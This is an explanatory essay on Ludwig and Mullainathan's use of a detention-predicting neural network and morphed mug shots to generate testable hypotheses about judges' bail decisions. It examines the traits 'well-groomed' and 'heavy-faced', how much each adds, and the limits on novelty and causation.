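Friederich and colleagues called some of their rules for quantum optics new, but they had not asked physicists for their expectations beforehand. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) measured novelty more explicitly. They trained a network to predict from a defendant's photograph whether a judge would order detention before trial. They used the network to find two facial traits associated with detention, then calculated how much these add to a prediction that already includes the traits psychologists had named.

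Ludwig and Mullainathan study judges. They do not claim that a defendant's face shows how that defendant will behave, an idea they dismiss as phrenology.

### What the photograph predicts

The data come from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Within 24 to 48 hours of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on how likely the defendant is to flee or be rearrested. Judges ordered detention in about 23 per cent of cases.

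One model learned from the police photographs, known as mug shots, and another from the charge, prior record, age and sex. On 9,604 cases outside the training data, the two models together had an AUROC of 0.780, and the photograph model alone had 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the photograph alone reaches

$$\frac{0.625 - 0.5}{0.780 - 0.5} \approx 45\%$$

of the combined advantage over chance. Another measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of variables explains. The photograph explains 3 per cent of the variation in judges' decisions and the two models together explain 11 per cent, so on this measure its share is about 27 per cent. A photograph also shows a defendant's sex and approximate age, which are in the record too. Neither share therefore measures what the photograph adds to the record.

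To find out whether the network had just rediscovered known influences, Ludwig and Mullainathan recruited online workers to rate the photographs for skin tone and four traits from earlier psychological research: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other workers saw pairs of real mug shots, matched for sex, race and approximate age, and earned money for correctly guessing which defendant the judge had detained. The guesses were meant to capture anything people could sense in a face, even if they couldn't put it into words. These workers guessed correctly 51.4 per cent of the time.

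Demographics, the four traits and the guesses together explain 22 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, and sex alone explains almost 20 per cent. The unexplained part could be a discovery or simply error, so the test is whether it helps to predict real decisions. Demographics and the four traits predict judges' decisions with an $R^2$ of 0.0162, compared with 0.0331 for the network's prediction alone and 0.0380 for everything together, including the guesses. The network's predictions evidently use information in the faces that the list of known traits left out.

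The main regressions show what is new compared with other facts about a defendant's appearance and background. They do not show what would remain after accounting for the case itself, because they leave out the charge and the prior record.

### From a map to a pair of faces

Ludwig and Mullainathan first considered saliency maps. As a trial, they trained a network to estimate a defendant's age, which people can already judge, and drew a map of one face. The map highlighted almost all of it, because nearly every part of a face changes with age. They also raised the familiar objection that a map marks a feature without showing what change to it would alter the prediction. They did not test whether people could name a trait from such maps.

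A gradient contains the missing direction, since it shows which way to change each pixel to raise the prediction. But most combinations of pixels are not faces, and a picture altered in this way soon stops looking like one. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore trained an image generator $G$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic mug shot, and changed those numbers instead of the pixels. In outline, each step is

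$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,\nabla_z\, m(G(z_t)),$$

where $m$ is the detention model and $\eta$ is the size of the step. After many small steps, the face has "morphed" into a similar one with a higher predicted risk. Subtracting the gradient lowers the risk. In one pair, the predicted probability of detention is 13 per cent for one face and 41 per cent for the other. DeGrave and colleagues had used generated pairs in a similar way to audit skin-lesion classifiers.

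Ludwig and Mullainathan then asked independent participants to name the difference between the faces in each pair, and counted a trait only if a sizeable share of them named it. They did not name the differences themselves because they might have projected their own ideas onto the faces, as people do with inkblots. Delavari and colleagues had accepted that risk when they interpreted their pictures of retinas.

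The procedure worked well on age. Participants picked the older face in 97.8 per cent of pairs, although they were told only whether each choice was right and not that the pairs differed in age. When they described the difference, 81.5 per cent of their reports mentioned age or hair colour.

Each of 54 participants saw 50 pairs of faces and learned after each pair which face had the higher predicted risk of detention. Their accuracy was little better than chance at first and reached 67 per cent after 30 pairs. Three research assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted the participants' descriptions into categories. Nearly 40 per cent of participants mentioned how well-groomed the defendant looked.

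Ludwig and Mullainathan then repeated the procedure with a new model, trained on pairs of detained and released defendants who had the same grooming score, so that grooming could no longer predict the outcome. Another 52 participants saw faces morphed with this model. About 22 per cent of their comments referred to a wide, round or puffy face, which the study calls "heavy-faced".

Separate groups of online workers rated real mug shots for each trait on a nine-point scale. Well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants were both more likely to go home:

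| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in detention rate from the lowest-rated quarter to the highest | 5.5 points | 7 points |
| Fall in detention rate per standard deviation | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Share of the variation in the network's predictions that the trait explains alone | 2.5% | 3.8% |

By comparison, the detention rate was 4.8 points higher for people arrested for violent offences than for others. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative importance of the facial traits, because the facial-trait figure compares only the two extreme quarters of defendants, while the offence figure includes everyone.

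### What each trait adds

A trait can predict an outcome well on its own and still add nothing to what people have already named. The added information is the rise in explained variance when the new trait $t$ joins the known variables $K$:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2(K \text{ and } t) - R^2(K)$$

An invented example with four defendants shows the difference. Their predicted risks stay the same in both versions, but their grooming changes.

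| Defendant | Predicted risk | Grooming, version A | Grooming, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 10% | Tidy | Tidy |
| Woman | 20% | Untidy | Tidy |
| Man | 30% | Tidy | Untidy |
| Man | 40% | Untidy | Untidy |

The average risk is 25, and the squared distances from it add up to 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500. If we know only each defendant's sex, the best predictions are 15 for the women and 35 for the men. These are off by 5 for each defendant, which leaves 4 × 25 = 100 unexplained, so $R^2$ is 1 − 100/500 = 0.8. In version A, grooming alone gives an $R^2$ of only 0.2, but adding it to sex raises $R^2$ from 0.8 to 1. In version B, grooming alone gives 0.8 and adds nothing to sex, because it carries the same information.

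The table below applies this measure to the real traits. The column for the network's predictions shows information about the model, and the one for judges' decisions shows information about the world. The figures are adjusted slightly for the number of variables.

| Variables in the regression | Network's predictions | Judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, the four known traits and workers' guesses | 0.2228 | about 0.018 |
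| The same, with well-groomed | 0.2361 | 0.0183 |
| The same, with well-groomed and heavy-faced | 0.2727 | 0.0218 |

The "about 0.018" is a rough calculation from the published coefficients. The two traits add 5 percentage points to the explained variation in the network's predictions, but almost three-quarters of that variation is still not explained by any named variable. For judges' decisions, the two traits raise $R^2$ by about 0.004. Adding the network's own prediction to the known variables would raise it by about 0.020, so the two traits recover roughly a fifth of that gain.

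Ludwig and Mullainathan report a more favourable figure, that the two traits alone explain about 28 per cent as much of judges' decisions as all the named variables together (0.0061 divided by 0.0218). But part of that 0.0061 overlaps with variables that people had already named, as in version B of the example.

The overlap is mostly in grooming. When grooming is the last variable to enter the regression of judges' decisions, $R^2$ rises by only 0.0003 and the trait is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. Heavy-facedness adds 0.0035 when it enters last, and it remains significant even when the regression includes the network's prediction. Most of the demonstrated new information about judges therefore comes from heavy-facedness, which fewer participants named.

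This measure can also undervalue a new trait, because it credits any shared variation to the older ones. The network's predictions are lower for more attractive defendants until grooming is added to the regression. Attractiveness then makes no significant difference, although a weaker effect returns when heavy-facedness is added as well. Judges may be responding partly to grooming that earlier researchers recorded as attractiveness. If so, "well-groomed" would be a better description of something researchers already partly knew, and the increase in $R^2$ from adding it would understate its value.

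Two workers' grooming ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14. Averaging about 11 ratings for each test photograph reduces the noise, but what remains probably makes grooming look weaker than it is. Noise in the workers' guesses has the opposite effect. Guesses that are right 51.4 per cent of the time are a poor measure of what others know but cannot say, so including them removes little of that knowledge.

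Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside another 19,009 cases and did not use them until the journal had accepted the paper, to guard against results that held only in the test data. They report that the main findings were similar on those cases.

### What practitioners said

People who work in the courts might already have known about both traits, but 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society mentioned neither when Ludwig and Mullainathan asked them how judges decide whom to detain. The staff talked about judges' misunderstandings of the law, defendants' criminal records, and judges' failure to appreciate the circumstances behind those records. Race was the only aspect of appearance they mentioned.

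The staff then saw pairs of real mug shots and guessed which defendant a judge would be more likely to detain. When asked afterwards what mattered in a defendant's appearance, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but neither was among the most common answers. Because the staff also answered an open question before seeing any pictures, this procedure is close to the test of having experts write down in advance which features they think matter.

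The practitioners' guesses were much better than the online workers'. On the photographs they assessed, their guesses had an $R^2$ of 0.0165 for judges' decisions, almost the same as the network's 0.0166. Combining the two gave 0.0338, slightly more than the sum. The combined figure would have been much lower if the practitioners had been responding to the same things as the network, so their guesses apparently contained different information from the network's predictions, and about as much of it.

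The practitioners' guesses overlapped somewhat with the two named traits. The traits alone had an $R^2$ of 0.0131 on these photographs. Combining them with the guesses should have given an $R^2$ of about 0.0296 if the two were unrelated, but it gave 0.0246. The guesses therefore already accounted for over a third of what the traits explained, even though few practitioners had named either trait. Ludwig and Mullainathan regard the difference between the two combined figures as small, and with only 360 guesses all of these figures are imprecise.

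The practitioners all worked on the defendants' side. Ludwig and Mullainathan did not ask the judges whose decisions they had modelled, so the judges may have known that they noticed a neat appearance.

### Words that anyone could have used

Both traits can be described in ordinary words, and a good guesser could have proposed them without a network. A researcher who had tested everything the practitioners mentioned after seeing the photographs would have tested both. The study shows that the morphed faces led quickly to two traits worth testing, but not that the faces were needed to find them.

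Ludwig and Mullainathan could reply that a trait nobody has thought to test is still new, even if the word for it is familiar. The practitioners did not say that defendants with heavier faces were more likely to be released, and their guesses did not contain most of that information. Someone could also have correctly listed "face shape" as a possible influence without knowing whether a wider face helped or harmed the defendant.

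A more basic limit, which the economists concede, is that the procedure cannot produce a concept people do not yet understand, because people have to name the difference. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, likewise notes that human intuition remains essential to the process. She suggests that language models might do the naming instead, but warns that they may be confined to existing knowledge because they learned from existing literature.

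Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, agree with Delavari and colleagues that it does not matter where a hypothesis came from if it passes a test on new data. They count "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" as new hypotheses that passed such a test.

Ludwig and Mullainathan expect their method to be most useful for images, text and recordings over time, and less useful for tables whose columns people have already named. Later work has applied the method beyond photographs. According to Dell and Rambachan, one group morphed electrocardiograms and found a new feature of the trace that predicts sudden cardiac death, and another used child-protection case notes to look for how the best investigators differ from the rest.

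### Several changes at once

A morphed face may differ from the original in more ways than the participants mention. Liang says the morphing changes only the features relevant to the prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan are more cautious, saying that anything in the picture could change, including the background if it were related to detention. They also say that some of the pairs meant to hold grooming constant still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age.

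*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with another kind of image generator. Researchers told a model to make the same people look innocent or criminal, and software could tell the two sets of images apart with about 97 per cent accuracy. But the model had given the "criminals" mug-shot backgrounds, booking placards and identifying text, which would have been enough to explain the result even if the faces had not changed. The researchers rewrote the instructions to forbid these additions.

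The detention study avoids much of this problem because it includes ratings of real photographs. If participants had named an accidental by-product of the morphing, the trait would probably not have predicted judges' decisions on unaltered mug shots. The ratings cannot show that the network itself relied on grooming or face shape, because each could be correlated with some other cue that the network used. A more direct test would be to change only the grooming in a face and measure how the network's prediction changed. Ludwig and Mullainathan made such faces but used them in an experiment with people.

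### Prediction and cause

A trait can predict detention without influencing the judge. A dishevelled defendant might have been drunk or violent when the police arrived, and the judge may have read about it in the arrest report, which the network never received. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing cause is beyond the scope of their study, but they offer some evidence. Both traits still predicted detention after they accounted for drug arrests and for workers' ratings of defendants' apparent mental health and socioeconomic status. Heavy-facedness was also distinct from baby-facedness, which earlier mock trials had linked to lenient treatment.

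The researchers then asked online participants to act as judges. Software randomly paired morphed faces with charges and prior records, so the faces were unrelated to the other facts of the case. Participants were more likely to detain defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. The effects were about as large as moving a defendant up the ranking of rearrest risk by 4 percentile points for grooming and 6 for heavy-facedness. This is good evidence that these features can influence people asked to make detention decisions, but the participants had no legal training and were not judging real defendants in a courtroom.

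Judges might also use appearance as a reasonable guide to risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that detention rises by 0.61 for each unit of predicted rearrest risk and by 0.70 for each unit of the network's photograph score. If judges cared about the face only as a sign of risk, rearrest would have to rise by 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14, for each unit of the photograph score. Among released defendants, it rose by only 0.61. The economists tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake. They acknowledge that nobody can observe rearrests among people in jail, and that appearance may bias the police too.

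A field experiment could test more directly whether defendants' appearance affects judges' decisions. In Chicago, defendants appear by video while everyone else is in the courtroom, and the courts have already changed the size of the screens. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest deliberately varying the screen's size, distance or angle, or changing how well-groomed defendants are.
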